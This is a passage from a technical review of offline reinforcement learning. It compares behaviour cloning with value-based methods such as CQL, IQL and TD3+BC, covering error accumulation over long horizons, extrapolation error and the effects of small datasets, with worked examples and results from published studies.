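*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested the accumulation separately from the problem of unseen actions. Its test task is a combination lock with 256 to 4,096 states in a row and two actions in each. The right action moves the agent forward and the wrong one sends it back to the start. Every step costs 1 point until the agent reaches the end. The datasets covered all states and both actions evenly, so no target relied on an action missing from the data. The experiment compared one-step Q-learning with a 64-step version:

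1. The one-step version's success rate fell faster as the lock grew longer.
2. Both versions fitted their own targets about equally well, but the one-step Q-values were much further from the true ones.
3. The Q-values were less accurate the further a state was from the end.
4. Larger networks, lower learning rates and slower target networks helped the one-step version little or not at all.

A low training loss is therefore weak evidence of accurate values. The versions' different datasets do not explain the gap, because the one-step version did even worse on the 64-step version's data.

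In one robot task from the same paper, an arm has to switch off the lights in a puzzle with 20 buttons. In the data, the arm presses buttons in arbitrary order. The table gives success rates averaged over five goals.

| Transitions | BC | One-step TD | 25-step TD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 0% | 17% | 0% |
| 10 million | 1% | 19% | 40% |
| 100 million | 0% | 19% | 71% |
| 1 billion | 0% | 16% | 71% |

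One-step TD gained nothing from a thousandfold increase in data. Its values stayed between 0 and 1, so runaway growth can't explain the failure. Poor coverage is also an unlikely explanation, because the standard methods generally improved with more data on easier versions of the tasks with fewer objects. At 1 million transitions, however, the 25-step version did worse than the one-step version. That may partly reflect tuning, because each method's settings were chosen on the billion-transition datasets.

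Longer returns also have a drawback. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models* points out that their rewards come from the behaviour policy's actions, so it is unclear which policy the learned values describe. If the recorded segments are poor, the values will reflect that poor behaviour.

For goal-reaching tasks, the chain of updates can be much shorter. *Transitive RL* (Park, Oberai and colleagues, 2025) estimates the value of a long route by multiplying the values of its two parts. Repeatedly joining equal halves covers 1,024 steps in ten rounds. On the 20-button puzzle with a billion transitions, the method succeeded in 97% of attempts, against 47% for Monte Carlo learning and 19% for one-step TD. With a humanoid robot in a giant maze, it matched Monte Carlo learning at 79%, while one-step TD reached 3%. Behaviour cloning scored 0% on both tasks. The method assumes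 that actions have predictable results, and extending it to general rewards is an open problem.

Jeon and Lee (2026) argue in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* that, in the worst case, splitting routes still leaves a chain of backups as long as TD's. *Transitive RL* splits each route at a random point and trains on long and short routes in no fixed order, so a long route's target may rely on short routes whose values are still wrong. Park and colleagues prove that random splits need only logarithmically many rounds, but their proof assumes an idealised table of values. Jeon and Lee always split at the midpoint and train the shorter pieces first. On the five hardest long tasks in OGBench, their method averaged 64, against 55 for the best earlier method.

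### How BC accumulates error

BC's training targets don't depend on its own estimates, so its errors accumulate only when the policy runs. A small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly unlike the recorded ones, where another mistake is more likely, and it may never get back.

Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell proved the classical bound in 2010 for a task of T steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. If the cloned policy differs from the demonstrator with an average probability of ε on the states the demonstrator visits, the probability that it makes a mistake during the task is at most εT. In the worst case, the first mistake ruins all the remaining steps, of which there are at most T, so the cloned policy's total loss exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT². With ε = 0.001, the bound is 10 for a task of 100 steps and 1,000 for a task of 1,000 steps, which is the largest total loss possible.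 If the agent can always recover within five steps, the excess loss is about 5εT, or 5 for the longer task.

With 1 / (1 − γ) in place of T, both bounds are quadratic in the horizon, but they rest on different assumptions.

| | BC | TD, in Kumar and colleagues' theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Source of error | Actions that differ from the demonstrator's | Q-values that miss their targets |
| Where the error must be small | On states the demonstrator visits | On dataset states, for every action that an allowed policy may take |
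| Coverage needed | The demonstrator's own states | Every state that the allowed policies can reach |
| Compared with | The demonstrator | The best possible policy |

The BC bound requires weaker assumptions about the data but also gives a weaker guarantee. A policy cloned from a poor demonstrator can satisfy the bound perfectly and still be poor, as in the button puzzle. The bound's assumption is also easier to check, because an engineer can estimate ε from recorded actions held back from training, while there is no such check for the Q-values of actions that nobody recorded.

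A long horizon can also hurt BC before any drift begins, because the right action now may depend in a complicated way on a distant goal. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, ordinary BC failed completely on the hardest task, which is to move eight cubes. Another version used two cloned policies, one to choose an intermediate goal 50 steps ahead and the other to choose the actions to reach it. With a billion transitions, this version succeeded in 27% of attempts, while even 50-step TD stayed at 0%.

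## How do offline methods contain these errors, and what do they leave in place?

In the robot example, ordinary Q-learning failed because the target for the long corridor used a Q-value of 10 for a locked door that the robot had not tried on either trip. Offline methods deal with that value in three main ways. Policy constraints keep the door out of the target because no recorded trip used it. Pessimistic methods allow the door but lower its value first. In-sample methods compute the target only from recorded actions, so they never use the door's value.

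### Policy constraints

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed batch-constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) in the paper that named extrapolation error. It trains a generative model on the recorded state-action pairs, so that, given a state, the model outputs actions like the recorded ones. Each update of the Q-function then takes four steps:

1. The generative model produces n candidate actions at the next state.
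2. A second network shifts each candidate by at most Φ, which adds some variety.
3. Two Q-networks score each candidate, and BCQ mixes the two scores with more weight on the lower one.
4. The target is the reward plus γ times the best mixed score.

The finished policy picks actions the same way. At the detour, a well-trained generative model would output only "on", so the target for the long corridor would be 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05, the correct value. The settings n and Φ control how tight the constraint is. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, the policy resembles BC, and with many candidates and a Φ that covers the whole action range, BCQ approaches Q-learning.

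Kumar and colleagues argued in 2019 that BCQ's constraint is too tight. In their tests, BCQ's returns were often close to BC's on data from a partly trained policy, and it did poorly on random data. If the behaviour policy acts almost at random, a policy that has to match its action frequencies will act almost at random too, even when the good actions can be identified from the data. Their method, bootstrapping error accumulation reduction (BEAR), uses a support constraint, which limits which actions the policy may take but not how often it takes them. In the idealised version, the policy avoids every action that the behaviour policy takes with probability below a threshold ε.

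The behaviour policy is usually unknown, so BEAR works with samples:

maximise the average of min over j of Q_j(s, a), with a drawn from π, subject to average MMD ≤ 0.05

The maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) measures the distance between a few recorded actions and a few actions sampled from the policy. With only four or five samples, it is not very sensitive to how often each action occurs, so it serves as a rough test of whether the policy's actions fall within the support of the data.

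Suppose 99 of 100 recorded trips turn left at the junction and collect nothing, and one turns right and collects 5. A clone collects 0.05 per trip on average. A support-constrained policy with ε below 0.01 can turn right every time and collect 5, but its entire gain depends on one record. If that record is wrong, the policy repeats the error on every trip, and the clone repeats it on about one trip in a hundred.

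The support constraint also improves the guarantee from the previous section, which was empty whenever an allowed policy could reach a state missing from the data. Kumar and colleagues prove that under the constraint the concentrability coefficient is at most

C(β) × ( 1 + γ(1 − ε) / ((1 − γ) f) )

where C(β) is the behaviour policy's own coefficient and f is the smallest share of the data that any reachable state has. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.05 and f = 0.001, the factor is about 94,000. The bound is finite, but far too loose to show that the errors are small.

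Fujimoto and Gu (2021), in *A Minimalist Approach to Offline Reinforcement Learning*, replaced this machinery with one extra term. They took TD3, an online actor-critic method, and added the BC loss to the actor's objective:

maximise the average over (s, a) in D of w × Q(s, π(s)) − (π(s) − a)², with w = α / (average size of Q)

They also rescaled the state features and changed nothing else. Dividing by the average size of Q keeps the balance between the two terms the same even if all the rewards are ten times larger.

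TD3+BC trains the policy to maximise wQ minus the squared distance from the recorded action a, where w is α divided by the average absolute Q-value. Suppose the action is a single number between −1 and 1, and Q rises in a straight line with slope g around a. The best action is then a + wg/2. If Q-values average 100 and the slope is 10, the default α = 2.5 moves the policy 0.125 away from the recorded action, compared with 0.05 at α = 1 and 0.2 at α = 4. A falsely steep slope of 100 would move it 1.25 at the default, usually to the edge of the range, so the imitation term limits the damage from extrapolation only while the false slopes are moderate. In Fujimoto and Gu's tests, α = 2 and α = 3 performed about equally well, while scores fell on some tasks at α = 1, which favours imitation, and at α = 4, which favours the Q-function.

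The squared distance can favour an action that appears nowhere in the data. If half the recorded drivers steer left round an obstacle (−0.8) and half steer right (0.8), the action with the smallest average squared distance from theirs is 0, which steers straight into the obstacle. BC with a single output has the same problem.

### Pessimism

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, left the policy alone and changed the Q-function's loss. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) minimises

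c × [ average over s in D of log Σ over a of exp Q(s, a) − average over (s, a) in D of Q(s, a) ] + ½ × TD loss

The log of the summed exponentials is close to the highest Q-value in the state, so the first term pushes down the action with that value. The second term pushes up the recorded actions. At the detour, where "on" is worth 4.5 and the door 10, the bracket comes to about 5.5. Training can reduce it by lowering the door's value or raising that of "on". The TD loss keeps "on" near its target but has no term for the door, so the door's value falls until it adds almost nothing to the sum, and "on" settles back at 4.5.

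The penalty also affects recorded actions when a state has several of them. At the junction, the data contain "left" (worth 0) and "right" (worth 5) once each. The table shows the values that minimise the CQL loss there, and how a policy behaves if it picks actions with probability proportional to exp Q, as CQL's analysis assumes.

| Penalty weight c | Q(left) | Q(right) | Gap | Probability of turning right |
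|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 4.08 | 3.16 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 2.06 | 2.94 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| 50 | 2.45 | 2.55 | 0.10 | 0.52 |

BC turns right with probability 0.5, and the CQL policy approaches that probability as c grows. A policy that always took the highest-value action would still turn right in every row, but when the gap is 0.1, a small fitting error can reverse the order. The penalty removes the door's false value, but if it is too strong, it also removes most of the gap the robot needs to choose where to turn.

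Kumar, Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this for a close relative of the loss above. The resulting policy maximises its return in the process implied by the recorded transitions, minus c / (1 − γ) times a penalty averaged over the states it visits. In each state the penalty is

Σ over a of π(a | s) × ( π(a | s) / β(a | s) − 1 )

where β is the behaviour policy. Always turning right costs 1 if half the recorded trips did so and 99 if one in a hundred did. CQL therefore resists the rare good turn that a support constraint would allow.

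They also show that with a large enough c, the learned value of a policy is no higher than its true value. The c needed is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of visits to each state, so a hundred times as many visits cut it to a tenth. A small dataset therefore needs a stronger penalty for the same guarantee, which brings the policy closer to BC.

A second kind of pessimism penalises actions whose value estimates vary between networks. *Uncertainty-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning with Diversified Q-Ensemble* (An, Moon and colleagues, 2021) introduced SAC-N, which trains N Q-networks instead of soft actor-critic's usual two and uses the lowest of their estimates in the target. If the estimates for an action have mean m and standard deviation σ, the lowest averages about m − 0.6σ with two networks, m − 1.56σ with ten, and m − 3.03σ with 500. Taking the lowest estimate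 biases the target downward, just as taking the highest biased it upward in the ten-action example. The penalty is small for recorded actions because every network fits the same targets there. With ten networks on the HalfCheetah medium data, random actions received a much larger penalty than recorded ones throughout training.

The method depends on the networks disagreeing about unseen actions, and often they don't disagree enough. SAC-N needed 500 networks on the Hopper medium data. An and colleagues traced this to the slopes of the Q-functions at the recorded actions. If all the slopes point the same way, the networks extrapolate in the same way and agree about unseen actions in that direction, however wrong they are. Their second method, the ensemble-diversified actor-critic (EDAC), adds a term that penalises aligned slopes:

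( η / (N − 1) ) × Σ over i ≠ j of ∇Q_i(s, a) · ∇Q_j(s, a)

where ∇ is the gradient with respect to the action and η sets the strength. EDAC needed fewer than 50 networks on the Hopper tasks, against 200 to 500 for SAC-N.

Both methods give all the networks the same target. In MSG, which Kamyar Ghasemipour, Shixiang Gu and Ofir Nachum published in 2022, each network computes a target from its own estimates, which keeps the errors more independent. The policy then maximises the mean estimate minus a multiple of the standard deviation.

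Ensemble pessimism can be less restrictive than CQL because it penalises an unfamiliar action only if the networks disagree about it. An and colleagues found that the distance between their policies' actions and the recorded ones varied over a wider range than it did for CQL's policies. But SAC-N fell behind on some of the robot-hand datasets, and they suggested that the very small size of one of them might be part of the reason.

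### In-sample learning

Implicit Q-learning (IQL), from Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, never evaluates an unrecorded action during training. It adds a state-value function V(s) and trains three networks:

1. V(s) moves towards the Q-values of the recorded actions in s. The loss is the squared difference, weighted by τ if the Q-value is above V(s) and by 1 − τ if it is below.
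2. Q(s, a) moves towards r + γV(s′) under the ordinary squared loss.
3. The policy copies the recorded actions, each with weight exp( β(Q(s, a) − V(s)) ).

The value that minimises the first loss is called the τ-expectile. It is the mean when τ = 0.5 and approaches the highest value among the recorded actions as τ approaches 1. At the junction, where one action is worth 0 and another is worth 5, V is 5τ. The short corridor's value is 4 + 0.9V, which gives 6.25 with τ = 0.5, 7.15 with τ = 0.7 and 8.05 with τ = 0.9, compared with a true best value of 8.5. None of the losses includes the locked door.

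IQL learns V and Q separately so that the expectile favours good actions rather than lucky transitions. If it took an expectile of the TD targets directly, an action that once led to a good state by chance would look good. The squared loss for Q first averages over the recorded next states. This helps only if the data contain more than one outcome for the same state and action, so IQL overvalues the sometimes-blocked corridor just as Q-learning does.

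The expectile also depends on how often each action occurs. If 99 of 100 recorded trips turn left and one turns right, V at the junction is 0.42 with τ = 0.9. Raising τ to 0.99 lifts it to 2.5, but then that one record has as much weight as the other 99 combined. A high τ therefore lets rare good actions raise the value of a state, but a single erroneous record can raise it too.

In the third step, β corresponds to 1/λ in the weighted imitation loss from the first section, so β = 0 gives behaviour cloning. With one left turn and one right turn in the data, β = 0.5 gives the right turn a probability of 0.92, and β = 3 gives it a probability of nearly 1. As β grows, the policy effectively learns from fewer transitions.

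IQL is a TD method because it bootstraps from V(s′), but its policy is trained by weighted imitation of the recorded actions. In BCQ, BEAR, TD3+BC, CQL and SAC-N, the policy is trained to choose actions with high Q-values, which tends to select the Q-function's overestimates, and those actions are then used in the next round of targets. IQL's policy does not affect its values. A bad Q-function can make the policy copy the wrong recorded action, but it cannot steer the policy towards an action that is overrated only because it is missing from the dataset. If IQL does worse than BC, the likely causes are misleading weights or too few transitions with a substantial weight.

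*Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) gives two ways to train a policy from IQL's value functions. One is weighted imitation, and the other is to train an actor to maximise Q with a BC term, as in TD3+BC. The second again uses Q-values at unrecorded actions, so a comparison between IQL and BC has to state which method it used.

| Method | Estimate used at the next state | How it gets a policy | Strength settings | Most cautious | Boldest |
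|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BCQ | Best of n generated actions | Picks the best generated action | n, Φ | BC | Q-learning |
| BEAR | Best of several actions from the policy | Maximises Q within the data's support | MMD limit | Close to the behaviour policy | Unconstrained actor-critic |
| TD3+BC | Lower of two Q-values for the actor's action | Maximises Q minus distance to the recorded action | α | BC | TD3 |
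| CQL | Penalised Q-value of the policy's action | Maximises Q | c | Behaviour policy | Soft actor-critic |
| SAC-N, EDAC | Lowest of N Q-values | Maximises the lowest Q-value | N, η | Only actions the networks agree on | Soft actor-critic |
| IQL | Expectile over recorded actions | Weighted imitation | τ, β | BC | Best recorded action |

### What the target still contains

Every method in the table computes its target as the recorded reward plus γ times an estimate at the recorded next state. The methods differ in how they compute that estimate, and none of them checks whether the recorded reward or next state is correct.

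Suppose someone alters one field in the robot's dataset. The left turn at the junction really ends the trip, but the record now gives the start of the building as its next state. Q-learning restricted to recorded actions, the idealised form of BCQ, then solves two equations:

Q(short) = 4 + 0.9 × Q(left)

Q(left) = 0.9 × Q(short)

The solution is 21.05 for "short" and 18.95 for "left", both well above the 5 points for turning right. These values imply that the robot can circle back and collect the 4 points repeatedly. In the real building it takes the short corridor, turns left, and ends with a return of 4. The clone, which uses no next states, still averages about 4.14.

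Containing extrapolation error does not help here. The left turn is a recorded action, so it satisfies a policy constraint, and CQL's penalty is not designed to lower its value. The networks in an ensemble all train on the same false record, so their estimates are unlikely to differ much. IQL with τ = 0.9 values "left" at 13.1 and "right" at 5, so it copies the wrong turn.

False rewards enter the same way and spread backwards through the same chain. Variants that replace the squared loss with a Huber loss or use quantiles reduce the influence of extreme targets, but still learn from the same records. Unlike false rewards, altered actions also damage BC's labels, and a policy constraint then pulls the actor towards the false action.

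These methods don't remove the accumulation described in the previous section either. They reduce the fitting error, but whatever remains still accumulates.

### Choosing the strength without trials

Several of these methods become BC at one extreme of their settings, so with the right setting they should rarely do much worse than BC. If one does, the cause may only be a poor setting for that dataset. An improvement over BC may also depend on a setting that nobody could have chosen from the data alone.

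The best settings for IQL vary by task. Kostrikov and colleagues used an expectile of τ = 0.9 with β = 10 for mazes, τ = 0.7 with β = 3 for locomotion, and τ = 0.7 with β = 0.5 for the robot hand and the kitchen. *Improving and Benchmarking Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2023) reports that raising the expectile too far cut IQL's total score by 16.2%, and leaving out reward normalisation cut it by 17.2%.

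Fujimoto and Gu found that removing details of CQL other than its penalty, such as first training the actor by imitation alone, substantially reduced performance on many tasks. The CQL paper mentions no separate validation tasks, so Fujimoto and Gu assumed that its creators had chosen these details with the test datasets in mind. They also found that the performance of offline-trained policies, including their own, varied greatly across the last ten evaluations of a run, so the result can depend on when training stops, which is another setting to choose.

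The usual way to choose is to run the candidates in the environment. Fujimoto and Gu evaluated each policy every 5,000 steps for a million steps, with ten episodes each time, or 2,000 episodes per training run. That is easy in a simulator but usually impractical on a patient or a physical robot. Even separating success rates of 70% and 60% by two standard errors takes about 180 episodes per policy, or 900 to compare five settings.

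Off-policy evaluation estimates a policy's return from the dataset, without access to the environment. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning*, consider these estimates generally too unreliable for choosing which policy to deploy, mainly because they also become inaccurate when the policy departs from the data. In their experiments, changing only the random seed could significantly alter the result of offline training.

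Some researchers include the number of trials in the comparison. Vladislav Kurenkov and Sergey Kolesnikov argued in 2022 that papers should report how each method performs under different budgets of online evaluations, and found that BC is often the better choice when the budget is small. Ksenia Konyushova and colleagues proposed in 2021 using a limited budget to test the most promising candidates instead of testing all of them equally. Bozkurt and colleagues use the same budget for additional training as well as testing. These approaches all need some access to the environment. BC has settings too, but they can be checked at least partly against held-back recorded actions.

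### The baselines in 2026

IQL is still a standard baseline. *Drift Q-Learning* (Houssaini, Danesh and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with BC, IQL, ReBRAC (a refined version of TD3+BC) and a range of newer methods. CQL is still used partly through Cal-QL, its successor for policies that will continue to learn online. Bozkurt and colleagues use Cal-QL alongside ReBRAC. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on SAC-N and EDAC. BCQ and BEAR now appear mostly as background, and *Drift Q-Learning* compares its method with BCQ in a toy problem but not in the main results.

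The newer methods mainly change the policy. Diffusion and flow models, the kinds of network behind many image generators, can represent several different good actions in one state, so they don't have to average a left turn and a right turn into a collision. They usually need several network evaluations to produce one action, but DriftQL, a method from Houssaini and colleagues, needs only one. During training, DriftQL generates a group of actions for each state, pulls each towards the recorded action, and pushes them apart so that they don't collapse into one.

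DriftQL still trains two Q-networks on ordinary bootstrapped targets, so it uses the recorded reward and next state as directly as TD3+BC does. Houssaini and colleagues call the weight that balances imitation against the Q-function DriftQL's most important setting, and they recommend tuning it separately for each environment. In one maze task, too little weight on imitation made performance collapse late in training. In general, too much prevents the policy from improving on the behaviour policy.

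## What changes when the dataset is small?

Most benchmark results for these methods come from datasets of 100,000 to 2 million transitions, but a robotics laboratory may have only fifty demonstrations of a task, or 10,000 transitions at most. Having this little data hurts value learning in several ways, only some of which also hurt BC.

### Fewer actions and fewer outcomes

If a behaviour policy chooses evenly among ten actions in some state, the dataset almost certainly contains all ten after 500 visits, but lacks about six of them after 5 visits. If each missing action is truly worth 0 and its estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1, the highest of the six estimates is about 1.27 too high on average. The smaller dataset therefore has an extrapolation problem that the larger one lacks.

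More data helps less when the behaviour policy is narrow. If the policy takes one action 99% of the time and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over nine others, the dataset still lacks about five actions on average after 500 visits to a state, compared with nearly nine after 5 visits. This fits the HalfCheetah result, where soft actor-critic still did poorly with extra expert data.

Cheng, Zhan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Look Beneath the Surface* that most of the state-action space falls outside a small dataset, and that methods which keep close to the data then generalise badly. When they cut D4RL's Walker2d medium and expert datasets from 1 million transitions to 10,000, recent offline methods lost much of their performance. The drop is well documented, but attributing it to missing actions is an inference, because shrinking a dataset also has all the other effects of small samples.

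A small dataset also contains fewer outcomes for each action it does include. The corridor that is blocked half the time is worth 4.25 on average, but after a single recorded trip it looks worth either 8.5 or 0. After a hundred trips, the standard error is still about 0.4. Choosing the highest of several such estimates adds an upward bias. If ten recorded actions are all truly worth 0, and single outcomes have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate is about 1.54/√n after n outcomes per action, which gives 1.54 with one outcome, 0.77 with four and 0.15 with a hundred.

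In-sample learning does not prevent this error, because all ten actions are in the dataset. BC avoids it by ignoring outcomes. The statistics are not in doubt, but the usual experiments provide little evidence of how much the effect matters in practice. D4RL's locomotion simulators are deterministic, so shrinking those datasets barely tests the effect.

### Many updates on few transitions

Researchers often use the same number of training updates regardless of dataset size. A million updates with batches of 256 transitions would use each transition about 256 times if the dataset has a million transitions, but about 25,600 times if it has 10,000.

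Training repeatedly on the same transitions is a particular problem when the network helps to produce its own targets. If the network overestimates the value of the next state, the target will be too high, and with enough updates the network will match it exactly. A large dataset tends to average out such errors, because many similar transitions with different targets update the same weights. A small dataset may have no similar transitions to correct the value, and the training loss will be near zero whether or not the value is correct.

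In *An Optimistic Perspective on Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Agarwal, Schuurmans and Norouzi (2020) trained Q-learning agents on the recorded training history of other Atari agents. Scores began to fall after a certain number of updates. They tested the agents in the games and reported the best result, so the reported scores don't reflect this decline. When they kept only 1% of the data but made the same number of updates, each remaining transition came up a hundred times as often, and the training loss diverged.

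The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests two explanations when a sophisticated offline method cannot beat BC. The dataset may contain too little information for a reliable improvement, or the method may be overfitting its value estimates. Park, Park and Lee (2025) ran an experiment that helps distinguish the two, in *Pretraining a Shared Q-Network for Data-Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They first trained the Q-network's shared layers to predict the next state from the current state and action, then ran TD3+BC as usual. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, the pretrained version with 10% of the transitions beat the ordinary version with all of them, at every data quality from random to expert.

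The pretraining used the same transitions as the value learning, so the 10% sample must have contained enough information to learn a better policy than ordinary TD3+BC learned from the full dataset. At least part of the small-data problem therefore lies in how the value network learns. The paper's explanation is that pretraining gives the network richer features, which can represent the true values more accurately. The rank of these features on 512 samples, used as the measure of richness, was higher with pretraining. This is consistent with less overfitting but does not measure overfitting directly.

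### Penalties that grow as counts shrink

The drawback of pessimism grows as data become scarce. A simple pessimistic rule lowers the estimated value of an action in a given state by b/√n, where n is the number of times the dataset contains that action in that state. For returns between 0 and 5, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, gives b ≈ 8 at 99% confidence.

Suppose one trip in ten turns right at the junction and collects 5, and the rest turn left and collect nothing.

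| Recorded trips | Right turns | Lowered value of right | Left turns | Lowered value of left | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 5 − 0.8 = 4.2 | 900 | 0 − 0.27 = −0.27 | right |
| 10 | 1 | 5 − 8 = −3 | 9 | 0 − 2.67 = −2.67 | left |

The proportions are the same in both datasets, but with the smaller one the rule picks the common action over the good one. The cloned policy still turns right on a tenth of its trips and averages 0.5, while the pessimistic policy earns no reward. More often, a strong penalty would bring the policy close to the behaviour policy, so value learning would lose its advantage over BC but not do much worse.

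Deep-learning methods rarely count state visits, because states rarely repeat in a continuous space. CQL uses a constant penalty weight c, so an engineer who keeps the default on a much smaller dataset loses CQL's guarantee of conservative value estimates.

The square-root rule is a theorem, but the evidence that excessive caution causes the losses seen in practice is less direct. Cheng and colleagues loosened the constraint in their method, TSRL. It learns one model that predicts how the state will change and another that reconstructs the change backwards from the next state. It treats an unrecorded action as reliable if the two models' predictions are consistent and the action's encoded form resembles that of a recorded action. With 1% of the original samples, TSRL clearly outperformed recent offline methods. It also uses the models to build better inputs for the Q-function and to generate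 extra data, so the looser constraint may not be the only reason it did better.

### When every demonstration succeeds

People who collect demonstrations for BC usually keep only the successful ones. That suits imitation, but value learning depends on the contrast between good and bad outcomes, and in these datasets every recorded action leads to a good one.

Suppose a robot has to push a peg 12 mm into a hole. It gets a reward of 1 when the peg is fully in, and γ = 0.9. In one demonstration, the operator moves the peg 2 mm per step and finishes in six steps, so the correct value of the first action is 0.9⁵ = 0.59. In another, the operator moves it 4 mm per step and finishes in three, so the correct value is 0.9² = 0.81.

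If the Q-function continues the straight line through those two points, its predicted value rises by about 0.11 for each extra millimetre per step. At the arm's limit of 15 mm per step, it predicts about 2.0, twice the largest return the task allows. An unconstrained actor would choose that speed and ram the peg into the board. The dataset contains no crashes, and a single one would have given the Q-function a low value to fit at high speed. A behaviour-cloned policy would choose a speed between 2 and 4 mm per step.

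If a penalty such as CQL's works perfectly, it brings the policy back to the speeds in the demonstrations. The policy can then improve on BC only by preferring the faster one.

In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions*, Dodeja, Biza and colleagues (2026) compared BC with Cal-QL, a variant of CQL, on a real robot arm. The task was to insert a 3D-printed peg into a board with 1 to 2 mm of clearance, from varying starting positions. They trained both methods on the same 50 successful human demonstrations.

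| Policy | Success over 20 trials |
|---|---|
| BC | 70% |
| Cal-QL, deterministic actions | 10% |
| Cal-QL, actions sampled at random from the policy | 20% |

The version that sampled its actions made abrupt movements that were not in any of the demonstrations, and these caused four safety violations during the tests. Dodeja and colleagues conclude that offline reinforcement learning cannot learn a good Q-function from small sets of successful demonstrations.

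A gap of 50 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, even with 20 trials per policy, but its cause is less certain. Cal-QL trained for 250,000 updates of 256 transitions each. Since no demonstration was longer than the task's limit of 200 steps, each transition would have been sampled at least 6,400 times on average, so overfitting could have contributed as well as the lack of failures in the data. The networks also differed, since the clone used an image encoder pretrained on a large collection of photographs, while the paper describes its reinforcement learning agents as using a small convolutional network.

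The simulated tests make it unlikely that the image encoder is the full explanation. On three Robomimic tasks where the policies received object positions instead of images, BC succeeded in 58% to 60% of attempts. CQL and Cal-QL stayed at 0%, even after hundreds of thousands of steps of online practice without the original demonstrations. On a kitchen task with only 19 demonstrations, all successful, BC reached 69%, while Cal-QL reached 7% after 100,000 online steps and 23% after 300,000. The gap was smaller on a task where a robot hand turns a pen. Before any online practice, CQL succeeded in 70% of attempts and Cal-QL in 71%, against 90% for BC.

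Dodeja and colleagues' own method, Q2RL, gets its Q-function from the clone. They assume that demonstrators choose actions with probability proportional to exp(Q/α), which can be rearranged to give

Q(s, a) = V(s) + α log π(a | s) + α × entropy of π in s

where π is the clone, α is a constant and entropy measures how spread out the clone's choices are. An action that the clone considers unlikely automatically gets a low value. V comes from running the clone on the robot and recording the returns, which include its failures. After further practice, Q2RL succeeded in all 20 peg-insertion trials. That fits the idea that the demonstrations lacked contrast, but Q2RL needs access to the robot, so it does not solve the offline problem.

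### How BC overfits

BC also does worse when data are scarce, because it makes larger errors on unfamiliar states. But it can overfit a surprising amount and still perform well. Park and Levine (2026) studied this in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* using OCBench, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The demonstrations come from scripts that imitate the narrow, smooth movements of human operators, so the researchers could generate as many as they needed.

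In one study, researchers trained behaviour cloning (BC) policies on 30,000 demonstrations of one task and 10,000 of another. The loss on held-back data began to rise partway through training, the usual sign of overfitting, but the success rate generally did not fall. Stopping when the held-back loss was lowest would have produced a policy with a substantially lower success rate than the final one. Held-back loss is therefore a less reliable guide for tuning BC than it seems.

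More data sometimes made the clones slightly worse. On a block-moving task, clones trained on 50,000 demonstrations did worse than clones trained on 10,000 from the same source, and on a second task clones trained on 30,000 did worse than those trained on 10,000. The differences were statistically significant, with four independently drawn datasets at each size. Making the networks four times larger did not remove the effect.

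Park and Levine suggest that an overfitted clone follows the nearest recorded trajectory more closely, which keeps it from drifting into unfamiliar states. They leave this hypothesis open. If it is right, it would also explain why memorising is safer for BC than for TD. A clone that memorises its labels reproduces actions a demonstrator took, whereas a Q-network that memorises its targets stores some of its own errors, and the policy then favours the actions with the highest values.

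Park and Levine's study covers BC and excludes reinforcement learning. Even its smaller datasets contained 200 times as many demonstrations as the peg-insertion study used, so its results do not show that BC performs well with fifty.

### Shrinking a dataset on purpose

The cleanest way to measure the effect of size is to retrain on a random part of the same dataset, because the quality of the behaviour stays the same on average. In an early example, first published in 2019, Agarwal and colleagues kept 1%, 10%, 20%, 50% or 100% of the trajectories in the 50 million transitions recorded for each of five Atari games. With at least 10% of the data, two Q-learning methods still performed about as well as a fully trained online agent on most of the games, but their scores collapsed with 1%.

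That 1% is still about 500,000 transitions, far more than most robotics datasets contain. Agarwal and colleagues report that BC did poorly on the full dataset because so many different policies had produced it, but they did not run BC on the subsets. The experiment therefore shows where Q-learning broke down, but not whether BC would have done better there.

In their pretraining study, Park, Park and Lee later ran a version of the same test, but kept individual transitions at random instead of whole trajectories, which is harder on TD. In a 10% sample of transitions, nine out of ten next states have no recorded action, so training never fits a Q-value there and the targets rely on generalisation from other states. These missing actions do not affect BC, but the researchers did not include plain BC in this test.

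Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026), in *Offline Behavioral Data Selection*, shrank the data for BC alone. On D4RL's locomotion tasks, BC policies trained on a random 1% to 5% of the data reached about 90% of their full-data performance, which levelled off beyond roughly 10,000 examples, though more slowly on expert data. For the datasets from weaker policies, however, Lei and colleagues had replaced the recorded actions with those of a near-expert policy that an offline reinforcement learning algorithm had learned from the full dataset. On those datasets, BC was imitating the result of value learning on abundant data, so its success with 1% is weak evidence of how it would do on a small sample of the raw records.

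Ballentine, Bapat and Cowlagi (2026), in *Mitigating Data Scarcity in Spaceflight Applications for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared BC with a value-based method, BPPO, on a simulated planetary lander. BPPO starts with a clone, learns Q-values by bootstrapping from the recorded next actions, and then improves the clone in small steps. With 25 trajectories, the average landing error was 19.4 for BC and 14.4 for BPPO. With 1,000, it was 3.4 and 2.8. BPPO had the lower error at both sizes, which counts against the claim that small datasets always favour BC, but the evidence is weak. The researchers used one random seed and chose the best version of each policy by testing it in the simulator. They also used simulator results during BPPO's training to decide when to replace its reference policy with a better one, which helps keep it from doing worse than the clone.

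| Study | How the data shrank | Methods at the smaller sizes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
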